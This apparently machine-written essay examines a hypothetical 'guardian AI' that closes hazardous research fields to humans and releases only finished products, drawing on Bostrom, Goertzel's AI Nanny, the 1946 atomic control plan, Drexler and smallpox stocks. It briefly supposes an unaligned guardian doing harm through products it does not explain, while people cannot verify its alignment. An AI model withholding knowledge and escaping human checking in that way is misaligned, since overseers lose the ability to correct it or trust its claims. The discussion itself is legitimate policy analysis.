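# A guardian AI that does hazardous research itself and releases only the products

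## What is a guardian AI that releases only products, and what is it for?

A guardian AI is a hypothetical superintelligent system with the power and the mandate to prevent the development of catastrophic technologies. It would have to close some areas of research to people, who would then lose the benefits that research would have produced. The guardian could preserve some of those benefits by doing the research itself and releasing the finished products, such as medicines, materials and devices, without the science behind them.

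Suppose the guardian has closed virus engineering to humans because the skills that would produce new treatments would also produce new plagues. Some years later, hospitals receive vials of a drug that stops a fatal inherited brain disease with one injection. A leaflet lists the dose, storage temperature, side effects and patients who should not have it. Doctors give the injection and patients recover, but no doctor can explain why, no university teaches the subject, and no company could make a second batch. If a patient reacts in a way the leaflet does not cover, the doctor can ask only the guardian.

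The closed branch of biology is a restricted field, an area of research that the guardian closes to everyone but itself. The vials are an example of product-only release, which means giving people the useful outputs of a restricted field while withholding the theory, the mechanism and the production method. This is much more restrictive than an ordinary trade secret. When a company hides a recipe, the general science is still public and rivals may try to match the product, which nobody else may do in a restricted field.

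### The choice between danger and stagnation

The case for a guardian AI rests on the idea that some discoveries are too dangerous for the world as it is now. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom hypothesizes that the urn holds at least one black ball, and people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

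Bostrom's exact hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing highly illegal things, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

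His main illustration is a counterfactual about nuclear weapons. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. In the counterfactual, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction on a walk in 1933, would want to keep this secret. But his colleagues would have little reason to stop publishing unless he explained the danger, and explaining it would spread the knowledge further. A government ban on nuclear physics would leave the excluded physicists wondering what had prompted it. Some would work out the answer, and scientists abroad would find it independently.

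One response Bostrom considers is stopping technological development altogether. This would require ending nearly all inventive activity everywhere, which he thinks is unrealistic. If it succeeded, it would itself be an existential catastrophe, which he calls "permanent stagnation". Preventing dangerous information from spreading is "at best a stopgap", since others can rediscover it. He favors giving up especially dangerous lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, and slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. These measures gain time, but they do not help where destruction has a permanent advantage.

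He thinks a combination of very effective preventive policing and strong global governance could stabilize most vulnerabilities. In his most extreme sketch, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software monitors the feeds. He estimates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, doing this for the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

A guardian AI is one conceivable way to supply that policing and governance, but Bostrom does not address what should then happen to the dangerous fields. The guardian could leave the knowledge open and intercept every attempt to misuse it, but it would have to succeed every time, for as long as anyone remembered the method. Or it could close the fields and accept the loss of their benefits. That loss would fall short of permanent stagnation, but it could still be very large if the most dangerous fields are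 also among the most fruitful, which seems plausible for biology. Product-only release is an attempt to avoid this choice by keeping the fields closed while continuing to provide their benefits.

A guardian also changes the argument about censorship. Bostrom's conclusion applies to a world in which other people remain free to investigate. A guardian that can detect and stop forbidden experiments would remove much of that freedom, so secrets should last longer. They may not last forever, though, because inspections would not catch an idea like Szilard's, which he had without using a laboratory.

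Bostrom comes near to product-only release in one practical suggestion. Instead of letting anybody buy a machine that synthesizes DNA, he proposes that a small number of closely monitored providers offer synthesis as a service. The customer would get the molecule without the machine. The chemistry would remain in the textbooks, though, so this restricts equipment and leaves knowledge alone. (The idea of giving dangerous research to one trusted body is older, and appears in the 1946 plan for atomic energy and in Eric Drexler's proposals for nanotechnology.)

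How much would secrecy about the science help? That depends on the kind of black ball, and Bostrom distinguishes several:

- Where a technology makes mass destruction easy for individuals, as in the glass-and-metal bomb, withholding the knowledge goes straight to the problem. The same is true, with more determined opponents, where a technology tempts powerful states to strike first.
- Where a great many people each gain a little from a slightly damaging act, as with a worse version of global warming, the harm comes from using the product. Hiding how it works does nothing, and the guardian would have to withhold the product too.
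- Where the research carries a hidden risk of accident, the guardian takes the risk over from human scientists and does not abolish it. Bostrom's example of such a mistake is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two isotopes of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. A superintelligence should make fewer errors of this kind, but no outside scientist would be in a position to catch the ones it made.

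### Goertzel's AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed building an AI that combines protection and provision. It would be somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. Its purpose would be to keep the planet safe while people worked out how to bring about a good Singularity, meaning the runaway growth of machine intelligence far beyond the human level.

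Goertzel's argument has five premises. Nobody can, in practice, stop technology from advancing. As it advances, people can do more damage with less money and intelligence. Humans will become less able to monitor what others are developing. A Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could reliably launch a good Singularity. A permanent or very long restraint on new technology would be undesirable, so the Nanny must eventually go away.

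Goertzel gave the system a list of built-in goals. It must help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of ordinary goods such as food, water, housing and computers, and it must prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals. It must also hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number he calls somewhat arbitrary. It should not alter its goals or rapidly raise its own intelligence. It should avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them in advance, and listen to thoughtful people who think it has misread its instructions.

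The mandates to abolish disease and to prevent threatening technologies are in tension. Goertzel names synthetic biology and nanotechnology among the things that could run amok, but they are also plausible routes to ending disease and scarcity. He does not explain how the two mandates fit together. The Nanny might look only for cures that need no dangerous science, supervise human researchers in the dangerous fields, or do the dangerous work alone and hand over the result, which would be product-only release. Goertzel expects "200 years of research and development" under the Nanny's protection, so he presumably did not mean to end human science, but he does not say which parts of it would stay open.

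When David Althaus (2011), in *LINK*, shared the essay on the forum LessWrong, a commenter called jimrandomh pointed out a similar conflict. The more intelligent successor would itself be a threatening technology, and preparing it would take research and prototypes. Carl Shulman replied that the mandate was probably against "unauthorized/unsupervised advancement". This is a sensible fix, but it turns a ban on a technology into a rule about who may work on it, and a restricted field is the strictest form of such a rule.

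The goal of avoiding actions that a majority would oppose is also hard to apply when products come without explanations, because it depends on what people would think if they were informed. In the same discussion, jimrandomh objected that people's reactions depend heavily on how someone presents an action, and that some actions are too complex for people to understand. A restricted field makes this worse, because the guardian must withhold some of the facts people would need to judge its actions. It could only predict whether they would consent, and they could not check the prediction.

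All this might not be temporary, despite the 200-year limit. A later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (Goertzel, 2012), allowed for a Nanny that would either delay the Singularity or prevent it forever. The difference matters for product-only release because living for a few generations with medicines that nobody understands is a much smaller sacrifice than living with them permanently.

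Goertzel proposed the Nanny without much enthusiasm. He called the idea odious and compared it to government, which he also considers odious and necessary. More recently, Liron Shapira introduced him on the podcast *Doom Debates* as believing that advanced AI is more likely to benefit humanity if its development is open and decentralized.

### What there is to disclose

"Withholding the knowledge" is too coarse a phrase, because there are several different things to know about a technology. They form a rough ladder:

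| Rung | In the case of the cure |
| --- | --- |
| 1. That it is possible | A cure for this disease exists |
| 2. What it does | One injection stops the disease, with certain side effects |
| 3. What it is made of | The substances in the vial and their proportions |
| 4. How it works | The events in the patient's cells that stop the disease |
| 5. How to make it | The materials, equipment and steps of production |
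| 6. The general theory | Principles for designing this cure, other cures and perhaps a plague |

Handing out the vials discloses the first two rungs, whatever the guardian intends. It also exposes the third in a sense, since anyone with a vial and a good laboratory can try to analyze the contents. Product-only release is therefore an attempt to withhold the top three rungs while disclosing most of the bottom three.

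The order is only approximate. Brewers knew how to make beer long before anyone knew about yeast, so the fifth rung does not require the fourth. Higher rungs are also not always more dangerous to release. General theory is often the most dangerous, because it lets people design things nobody has made yet, but in Bostrom's counterfactual a list of parts is almost enough to build a bomb.

In a recent case from cryptography, two companies chose where on the ladder to stop. In a joint statement of December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This announcement is the first rung. They disclosed a little of the second by saying that the findings were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. They also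 said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, which hints at the fourth. But they named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact timelines of discovery. Withholding the timelines makes sense because knowing how long a discovery took would help a rival judge how hard it is to repeat.

In July of the same year, Anthropic had disclosed much more. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened form of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, which is probably why the company could be open about them. In December, the public instead got a recommendation to move quickly to the newer standards, without the findings that made it urgent. This is still milder than product-only release would be, because outside cryptographers can examine the recommended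 standards for themselves and nobody has forbidden them to look for the weaknesses.

### What stays difficult with a guardian that means well

Product-only release makes sense only if the guardian is aligned, meaning that it competently pursues what is good for people and does not use its position for other ends. An unaligned guardian could easily do harm through injections it doesn't explain. Alignment is a large assumption. Goertzel thought a Nanny would be far easier to build than a self-improving AI that keeps its good intentions, while Vladimir Nesov, commenting on Althaus's post, thought it looked even harder. Several problems remain even if the guardian is aligned.

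Withheld knowledge may still reach people, and any route by which it does is called leakage. Theft is one route, and another is reverse engineering, in which people examine a product to recover how it works or how to make it. A third is rediscovery, in which people find the knowledge independently, without any access to the guardian.

A product can also do damage even if its secrets stay safe. Someone can repurpose it, meaning use it for a harmful end it was not made for, without understanding how it works. For example, a very strong, light material that improves aircraft can also improve missiles.

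Withholding the research also makes the products harder to check. Doctors who receive the cure can compare treated with untreated patients, but they cannot inspect the reasoning behind it. Judging a product only by how it behaves is called black-box testing, and it is weakest against rare or delayed harms. An aligned guardian may have established that the cure is safe, but people cannot directly observe that the guardian is aligned, so they have to decide whether to believe its claim.

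Even if a cure is safe and reliable, people who receive only the cure don't learn how it works. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain says a society accrues "intellectual debt" when it uses things that work before it knows why they work. Later research can ordinarily clear this debt, but in a restricted field people are not allowed to do that research, so the debt grows with every product they accept.

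The guardian becomes the sole provider, the only party able to make, repair or replace a technology that people depend on. If the guardian stopped working, existing supplies would run out and nobody would know how to make more. One possible precaution is knowledge escrow, which means storing the withheld knowledge so that people can access it only under agreed conditions, such as the guardian's failure. The store would have to survive whatever disabled the guardian, and it would be another target for theft.

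## Which earlier plans gave dangerous research to one trusted body?

The idea of giving a dangerous field to one trusted body is about eighty years old. In early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the State Department asked five consultants how the world could use atomic energy and avoid atomic war. David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power agency, chaired the group. Its leading scientist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb. The group reported to a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state. The State Department published the group's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as a basis for discussion, not as policy.

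### An owner for the world's uranium

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that only one international agency be allowed to mine uranium, which would make violations much easier to identify. Any other mine would be a violation, whatever its owner intended, and the report calls the opening of such a mine a "red light". Its consultants thought a treaty would fail if it let countries run their own reactors and relied on inspectors to check that they made no bombs. A reactor that generates power can also produce plutonium, so inspectors would have to judge what the operators meant to do with it, and rival governments would have strong reasons to cheat.

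The agency would be an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and operate the plants that made material suitable for bombs. This looked feasible because nobody could release atomic energy on a large scale without uranium, and rich deposits occur in relatively few places. The report says protection would be "vastly more difficult" if a common material such as clay or iron could be used instead. Virus engineering would be harder to control this way because its materials are much easier to obtain than uranium.

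The Authority would also research atomic explosives, and nobody else would be allowed to. The consultants reasoned that someone has to decide which activities are dangerous, and that the answer changes as science advances. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for example, were huge and used enormous amounts of power, so a copy would be hard to hide. But a smaller method might be found, and the Authority had to be the first to know. An agency that only policed the field would soon fail to recognize new dangers, and good scientists would not want to work for it. The same argument gives a guardian AI a reason to do research in a field it has closed to others, even if it never releases a product.

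The consultants, however, opposed giving the Authority a complete monopoly on atomic science. Such a monopoly "would be hard to live under", according to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, and resentment might make the plan lose support. They classed four activities as dangerous: mining and refining the ores, enriching uranium, producing plutonium, and developing explosives. Universities, companies and national laboratories could do nearly everything else, including using radioactive tracers in medicine, running small research reactors and, after some years, operating certain kinds of power station. The consultants saw the most room for national and private work in research, and wanted the Authority to encourage it vigorously. A guardian that closed all virus engineering to others would be restricting far more than they proposed.

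Even the dangerous plants would produce power for everybody, because making plutonium releases a great deal of heat. The consultants estimated that about half of all atomic power would come from the Authority's own plants. They suggested that the Authority could hand over electricity at the power station, or deliver steam, and let each country decide how to distribute it.

This is close to product-only release, except that they did not plan to hide the science, so the monopoly mainly covered ore and plants. They thought it unwise to shut outside experts out of the dangerous work. In the long run they expected the knowledge to "become general", as the section on the transition puts it. Even during the first negotiations, governments would need to understand the subject well enough to see that nobody was withholding anything important.

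### Denatured fuel

The consultants proposed to "denature" nuclear fuel, much as manufacturers make industrial alcohol undrinkable, so that countries could run their own power stations but could not easily turn the fuel into bombs.

To denature uranium 235 or plutonium, the Authority would mix in another isotope of the same element that spoiled it as an explosive but left it usable in a reactor. Isotopes of an element differ in atomic weight but behave alike in chemical reactions, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate them. Anyone who wanted the explosive back would need a plant of the same general type as those at Oak Ridge, though smaller. The Authority would lease out the fuel and remain its owner, which would also give its staff access to the reactors. The report estimated that a country diverting the fuel from one power station might need two or three years to make a small number of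 weapons.

The public could not check any of this because the technical facts were secret. *Time* magazine called denaturing the "heart & soul" of the plan and said that only a few insiders knew how it worked, though scientists around the world could guess.

On April 9, twelve days after the report came out, the State Department (1946) issued a statement by twelve scientists from the bomb project, including Oppenheimer. They said that a control system based only on denaturing would not be safe, and that the report had never claimed it would be. Building separation plants and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years, or only some months if the plants already existed. Without reasonable assurance that nobody had such plants, it would be unwise to count on even a year's delay. For some materials, denaturing would make a bomb much less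 effective but not impossible. The scientists still expected denaturing to help as one part of the larger scheme.

The scientists blamed the public misunderstanding partly on secrecy, and I think no reader outside the project could have known how far to trust the safeguard. People who knew the secret but did not run the Authority corrected the mistake in a statement. If a guardian AI controlled a restricted field, no one outside the guardian would know enough to make such a correction.

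### Why nobody built the Authority

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations, which he did on June 14, 1946. The Baruch Plan kept the Authority but added punishments for violators that no great power could veto. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, then work out controls. The Americans would not give up their bombs before the controls existed. At the end of the year ten of the twelve members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet agreement the plan went no further.

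Baruch's punishments made agreement harder, but the original report was also part of the problem. The United States would keep its plants and bombs at first and disclose its knowledge in stages. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reassured American readers that if the plan broke down during the transition, the facilities would still be on American soil, but this gave Soviet readers a good reason to refuse. The consultants expected the American monopoly to fade over five to twenty years, but the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in a little over three.

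A guardian strong enough to close a field would not need a treaty, so it could avoid this failure. But it would lose a protection that the consultants considered essential. They allowed for the Authority's collapse by planning to spread its plants and stockpiles among many countries. If one government seized those on its territory, others would have similar plants on theirs, and the government that seized them would still need a year or more to make enough weapons to matter in a war. If a guardian kept both the plants and the knowledge, nobody else could hold a comparable reserve against it.

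### Drexler's sealed laboratories

Forty years later, in *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler applied similar thinking to assemblers, still-hypothetical molecular machines that would build objects by putting atoms and molecules in chosen places. Some assemblers could copy themselves, and a malicious design might spread like a pest. Drexler thought such replicators would be far simpler to design than defenses against them, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system. The "leading force", his term for whoever developed assemblers first, would therefore have to contain them for a while.

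He was not very worried about accidents, since designers could make replicators that stopped after a fixed number of copies or needed an artificial "vitamin" found only in the laboratory. Theft worried him more, because thieves are intelligent. One of his answers was to give people limited assemblers, which would make only what their designers had programmed. They could make houses, computers and toothbrushes, but not weapons or dangerous replicators. To reprogram one, a user would need special tools that only assemblers could build.

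Limited assemblers would give people the products while the leading force kept the general-purpose machine, much as a guardian would release only the products of its research. Drexler expected them to reduce the temptation to steal the technology or develop it independently, since people would already have most of its benefits. That seems right, and it would help a guardian too. A researcher with a dying child has less reason to break the rules if the hospital already has the cure.

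But scientists would still want to run experiments and engineers to test designs. Drexler considered these needs legitimate and proposed sealed assembler laboratories to meet them. Each would be about the size of a thumb and plug into a computer. As the user built things on screen with a simulated arm and simulated atoms, a real arm inside the device would build them with real atoms. The working space would be no wider than a human hair but could hold millions of assemblers. Layers of sensors, an incendiary charge and a shell of diamond composite would surround it. If anyone tried to break in, the charge would destroy the contents and the shell would contain the blast. The Foresight Institute's later *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* compares a centimeter of wall around such a tiny device to a wall kilometers thick around a person.

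People could take knowledge out of Drexler's sealed laboratory but not the objects they made there, which is the reverse of a guardian releasing only products. A hobbyist could build a voracious replicator, study it and tell everyone how it worked, but could not remove it. Useful designs would go through a public safety review, and limited assemblers could then make them for general use. Everyone could take part in the research, including research on defenses.

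Which approach is safer depends on what an attacker lacks. If designs are useless without an unrestricted assembler, publishing them does little harm while every such assembler is sealed up. Once someone outside has an unrestricted assembler, they could use the published designs to build weapons. Releasing only products suits that case better, but it gives up the help of outside researchers who might have found a defense.

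Drexler expected that somebody would eventually get an assembler. To delay this, the leading force could destroy its records of how it built the first ones and divide up the work so that nobody knew more than a small part. Losing the designs of the early protein machines would not slow later progress, because those machines would soon be obsolete, but a rival would have to work out the early steps again. He called these measures "no more than delaying tactics". He thought that only "detailed, universal policing on a totalitarian scale" could stop independent development indefinitely, and that such policing by anything like a modern government would be about as dangerous as the development it was meant to stop.

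Drexler instead hoped to use the delay to build "active shields", automated defenses that would hunt dangerous replicators the way white blood cells hunt bacteria. He therefore saw secrecy as temporary, much as Goertzel later saw rule by an AI Nanny.

### Two laboratories for smallpox

Smallpox research now operates under an arrangement of this kind. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century (Asher, 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*). The last natural case was in 1977, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Only two laboratories may now keep and study the live virus, called variola. One belongs to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta, and the other is VECTOR, a Russian state center near Novosibirsk.

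A committee of outside scientists reviews every proposal to use the live virus. It also oversees inspections and the distribution of viral DNA to other researchers, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. Inspectors are supposed to visit each laboratory every two years. In the spring of 2026, they found nothing in Atlanta that needed immediate correction (WHO, 2026). But the schedule has slipped at times. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* list no visit to VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023.

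The system also depends on the goodwill of the two governments. The United States left WHO in January 2026 (CDC, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal*, 2026). A letter that Senator Kaine's office released in March 2026 warned that the withdrawal raised biosafety and biosecurity risks. The Atlanta inspection still took place, three months after the withdrawal.

Governments have kept the smallpox virus longer than they planned. *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* (Meyer, Ehmann and Smith, 2020) recounts that WHO's member states resolved in 1996 to destroy the stocks in 1999, but the date passed without their doing so. The World Health Assembly (2002) authorized a "further, temporary" retention. It endorsed keeping the virus again in 2024 and plans its next review by 2029.

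The research has supported some useful products. American regulators approved the drug tecovirimat in 2018 and the vaccine MVA-BN in 2019. Russia approved the vaccine OrthopoxVac and the drug NIOCH-14 in 2022. Health workers have used MVA-BN and tecovirimat against mpox, a related disease that has spread widely since 2022. WHO's *Progress reports* of 2025 note that the virus has developed resistance to tecovirimat in rare cases of prolonged treatment, and that studies of how well the drug works against mpox were still under way.

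Much of this work did not need the live smallpox virus, variola, judging by the National Academies' *Future State of Smallpox Medical Countermeasures* (2024). The established smallpox vaccines contain vaccinia, a milder relative. The main efficacy studies of tecovirimat used monkeys with monkeypox and rabbits with rabbitpox, while work with variola provided supporting evidence. Scientists have used the live virus mostly for checks, such as whether a drug works on many strains or whether a diagnostic test is accurate. The National Academies conclude that related viruses cannot fully replace it.

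Making the products did not ensure that people got them. WHO's *Global initiative launched to improve access to mpox vaccines* (2026) reports that poorer countries had little access to vaccines during the 2022 mpox outbreak, and that international agencies launched a shared stockpile only in August 2026.

One weakness of confining the smallpox virus is that nobody can be sure where all of it is. In 2014, staff at the National Institutes of Health in the United States found live virus in glass ampoules that had been forgotten for more than sixty years. *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections* cites this case as a reason not to rely on destroying the official stocks.

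The other weakness became public in March 2017, when the American company Tonix Pharmaceuticals announced a vaccine based on horsepox, a relative of smallpox that had apparently been extinct for decades. Scientists at the University of Alberta had recreated the virus from its genetic sequence, with modest funding from Tonix (Koblentz 2018, *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*). WHO's committee oversees research on live smallpox virus, not horsepox. Yet two of the scientists acknowledged that any method for assembling horsepox could also be used for smallpox, and that synthetic biology undermines the practice of securing a pathogen by locking up its stocks (Noyce and Evans 2018, *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*).

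Experts disagreed about how much the experiment had changed. *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* argues that the published account would help a group determined to make smallpox, and that printing the full details was unwise. Thiel (2018), in *Synthetic viruses*, saw no major change in the likelihood that smallpox would return. Koblentz found the scientific case for a horsepox vaccine weak and the business case weaker, which makes the risk harder to justify whatever its size. Even if Thiel is right about this one paper, keeping smallpox in two guarded freezers offers less protection as it becomes easier to make a virus without a sample.

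### What people could still decide

The Authority, the leading force and the smallpox laboratories all hold something physical that is hard to get. Scientific knowledge stays largely open under all three, apart from Drexler's destroyed records and the secrets the United States would have released in stages. This openness works as long as knowledge alone is not enough to do harm, and the horsepox synthesis shows how that can change. Product-only release is meant for fields where knowledge alone is already enough.

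Open knowledge also let people outside the trusted body take part in its decisions. The 1946 plan would have had governments help redraw the line between safe and dangerous work, but it left open which changes would need their approval and which the Authority could make alone. Drexler relied on public review of a new design before it left the sealed laboratory. For smallpox, member states vote on whether to keep the virus, outside scientists judge the experiments, and national regulators decide whether the evidence for a drug is good enough.

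A guardian could consult people on all these questions, but they would have to answer without knowing the science. The consultants wrote that an agency could deserve confidence only if it was qualified to keep re-examining the line between safe and dangerous, and a superintelligence would easily pass that test. They also wanted the nations of the world "thoroughly informed at all times" about the Authority's operations. A guardian could not keep nations that well informed about its work in a restricted field without revealing at least part of the science.

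## What happened when secret research delivered results without explanations?

Governments and companies have often given people the results of secret research but withheld the reasoning. None had a guardian's power to close a field, so outsiders remained free to look for the same knowledge. But the recipients were in much the same position that product-only release would put everyone in, and we can see how much they could check.

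| Case | What people got | What stayed secret | How long it held | What users could check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radioisotopes, from 1946 | Radioactive materials for medicine and research | Reactor engineering, plutonium production | About four years for small reactors, longer for large ones | Nearly everything about the samples |
| Data Encryption Standard, 1977 | A complete cipher | The reasons for its design | About 16 years | The cipher, but not the purpose of its tables |
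| Dual_EC_DRBG, 2006 | A complete random number generator | Where its constants came from | Seven years, with strong suspicion after one | That a back door was possible |
| Public-key cryptography at GCHQ, 1970–74 | Nothing | The whole idea | Two to six years | Nothing |
| Project Glasswing, 2026 | Repairs to software | Details of unrepaired flaws, and the AI that found them | Months, by design | Single repairs, but not the totals |
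| Cryptographic weaknesses, December 2026 | A warning and advice | Methods and affected algorithms | Still secret | The advice, but not the reason for it |

### Radioisotopes from the bomb project

A radioisotope is an unstable form of a chemical element that gives off radiation as it decays. Doctors use the radiation to treat tumors, and biologists use it to follow atoms through a living body. Before the Second World War, physicists made radioisotopes in tiny amounts with particle accelerators called cyclotrons and often gave them to colleagues.

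The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, changed the scale of radioisotope production. In 1943 it began building a reactor called X-10 at Oak Ridge as a pilot plant for making plutonium. The project then built its full-sized reactors in Washington State with a different cooling system, which left X-10 "something of an orphan", according to *Life and Death*, a Distillations review of the historian Angela Creager's book on the subject. But X-10 turned out to be excellent at making radioisotopes.

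The first shipment of radioisotopes left Oak Ridge on August 2, 1946, one day after President Truman signed a law that forbade sharing nuclear technology with other countries. By the following spring the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over from the Army, was offering more than 90 radioisotopes and sending out over 100 shipments a month. It charged $50 for a millicurie of carbon 14. The agency estimated in its *Second Semiannual Report to the Congress* (1947) that making the same amount in a cyclotron would have cost about $1,000,000. The $50 covered preparation and shipping but none of the cost of the reactor. By 1955 the agency had sent nearly 64,000 shipments, according to Creager's *Life Atomic* (2013).

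Customers got the isotopes but not the engineering of the reactors or the methods for producing plutonium. The general science was already public. The government's 1945 account of the bomb project described the "pile", as reactors were then called. Mitchell (1947), in *Applications of Recent Advances in Nuclear Physics to Cancer Research*, cited that account when he told cancer researchers in Britain that a pile could make isotopes in very large amounts. On the day it announced the program, the government declassified a short paper on making carbon 14 in a reactor.

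Users could therefore check almost everything that mattered to them. A laboratory with a radiation counter could measure how fast a sample decayed and what it gave off, and scientists already knew what to expect from the cyclotron years. The Manhattan Project also required researchers who used the isotopes to publish or otherwise share their findings, according to footnotes in the report of ACHRE, a later government inquiry into radiation experiments on people.

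Researchers used these shipments to make major discoveries in open science. Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase used radioactive phosphorus and sulfur to show that DNA carries genetic information, and Melvin Calvin used carbon 14 to work out the chemistry of photosynthesis. This is good evidence that people can do original research with materials they are not allowed to make. But biology was open, so Hershey and Chase understood the viruses and bacteria in their experiment. Researchers could not do the same if a guardian closed the field in which they wanted to use its materials.

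American politicians argued for years over whether an isotope was a thing or a piece of information. At first the United States sent none abroad. By mid-1947 Oak Ridge had 96 unfilled foreign requests, 73 of them for medical research and treatment. An American working in Copenhagen wrote home that European biologists were comparing American science with Soviet science (Creager, 2009, *Radioisotopes as political instruments, 1946–1953*). That August the Atomic Energy Commission voted four to one to allow exports. Lewis Strauss, who voted against, had pointed out that the commission could not control where an isotope went after it left the country.

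Strauss and his allies in Congress also suggested that exporting isotopes amounted to exporting nuclear information, which the law prohibited. In 1949 Senator Bourke Hickenlooper attacked a shipment of one millicurie of radioactive iron to a Norwegian defense laboratory, which wanted it for research on steel that might be used in jet engines. Oppenheimer testified that isotopes were no more useful for military atomic work than a shovel. The congressional committee eventually rejected the idea that the law's word "information" covered isotopes, as Physics Today reported in 1951.

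Although the committee was right about the law, Strauss had a point about the science. The commissioners themselves had noted that working with isotopes would give foreign scientists experience useful for developing atomic energy. A product can teach skills even if nobody explains how it was made, so a guardian AI would have to consider what its customers might learn from using its products.

Selling isotopes also brought in information. Foreign buyers had to report their results twice a year, use the material only for the stated purpose and let scientists from all nations visit. According to one official memorandum, if someone expected to apply for isotopes didn't, that person might be working on something more dangerous. A guardian AI could similarly learn a good deal from requests for its products.

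These conditions drove customers away once they had a choice. Britain and Canada, partners in the wartime project, built reactors and sold isotopes with fewer restrictions. Creager notes that within a year of starting, Britain was exporting more shipments than Oak Ridge. Late in 1950 the United States, Britain and Canada agreed to release data on low-power research reactors, including the nuclear properties of uranium that a designer would need (*Nuclear Data*, Physics Today, 1951). Time reported that large reactors and weapons stayed secret. By then the Soviet Union had the bomb, and there was little point in guarding the small reactors. A guardian would have no competitors, so its customers could not go elsewhere if they disliked its terms.

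Secrecy in the atomic program also hid things unrelated to bombs. The Commission sponsored or supplied radiation experiments, including some in which doctors injected unsuspecting patients with plutonium. Officials kept many such experiments secret to avoid public scrutiny, according to Distillations, and the public learned of them only in the 1990s. The patients' families could not have known whether the secrecy protected the country or the doctors. An aligned guardian would not conduct or hide such experiments, but people outside a restricted field would have the same trouble judging what its secrecy protected.

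### A cipher with unexplained tables

Isotopes were easy to check because they did not depend on any hidden reasoning. A cipher is harder to check because its users want to know that nobody can break it, even people who know more than they do.

In the early 1970s a banking customer asked IBM for a way to encrypt the messages between cash machines and a central computer. IBM's solution became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the United States adopted in 1977. The government published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for its design. Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained them 17 years later in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994).

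DES uses a 56-bit key to turn 64 bits of text into 64 bits of ciphertext in sixteen rounds. In each round it combines part of the message with part of the key and looks up the result in eight tables, called S-boxes, which each take six bits and return four. Everything else in the cipher is linear, so with badly chosen tables an attacker could find the key with simple algebra. Many people wondered where the numbers in the tables came from. Some suspected a trap door, a hidden weakness that would let the designers read other people's messages.

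In fact the designers had chosen the tables to resist an attack that outsiders did not know about, differential cryptanalysis. The attacker arranges for someone to encrypt two messages that differ in a known way. DES mixes in the key with an operation called exclusive or, written ⊕, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If *a* and *b* are matching parts of the two messages and *k* is part of the key, then

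(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

The key cancels out, so the attacker knows how the two inputs to a table differ without knowing either input. If that difference often leads to one particular difference in the outputs, the attacker can guess how the difference will pass through all the rounds. When a pair of ciphertexts matches the guess, the attacker can work out some of the key.

IBM's team made such guesses very unreliable. For any input difference, the 64 possible inputs to a table form 32 pairs. The team allowed no more than eight of the 32 to produce the same output difference, so a guess about one table is right at most a quarter of the time. If the tables behave independently, a guess that depends on *n* of them has at most a (1/4)ⁿ chance of being right. For 20 tables, this is less than one in a trillion. Other design rules ensured that any useful guess would depend on many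 tables.

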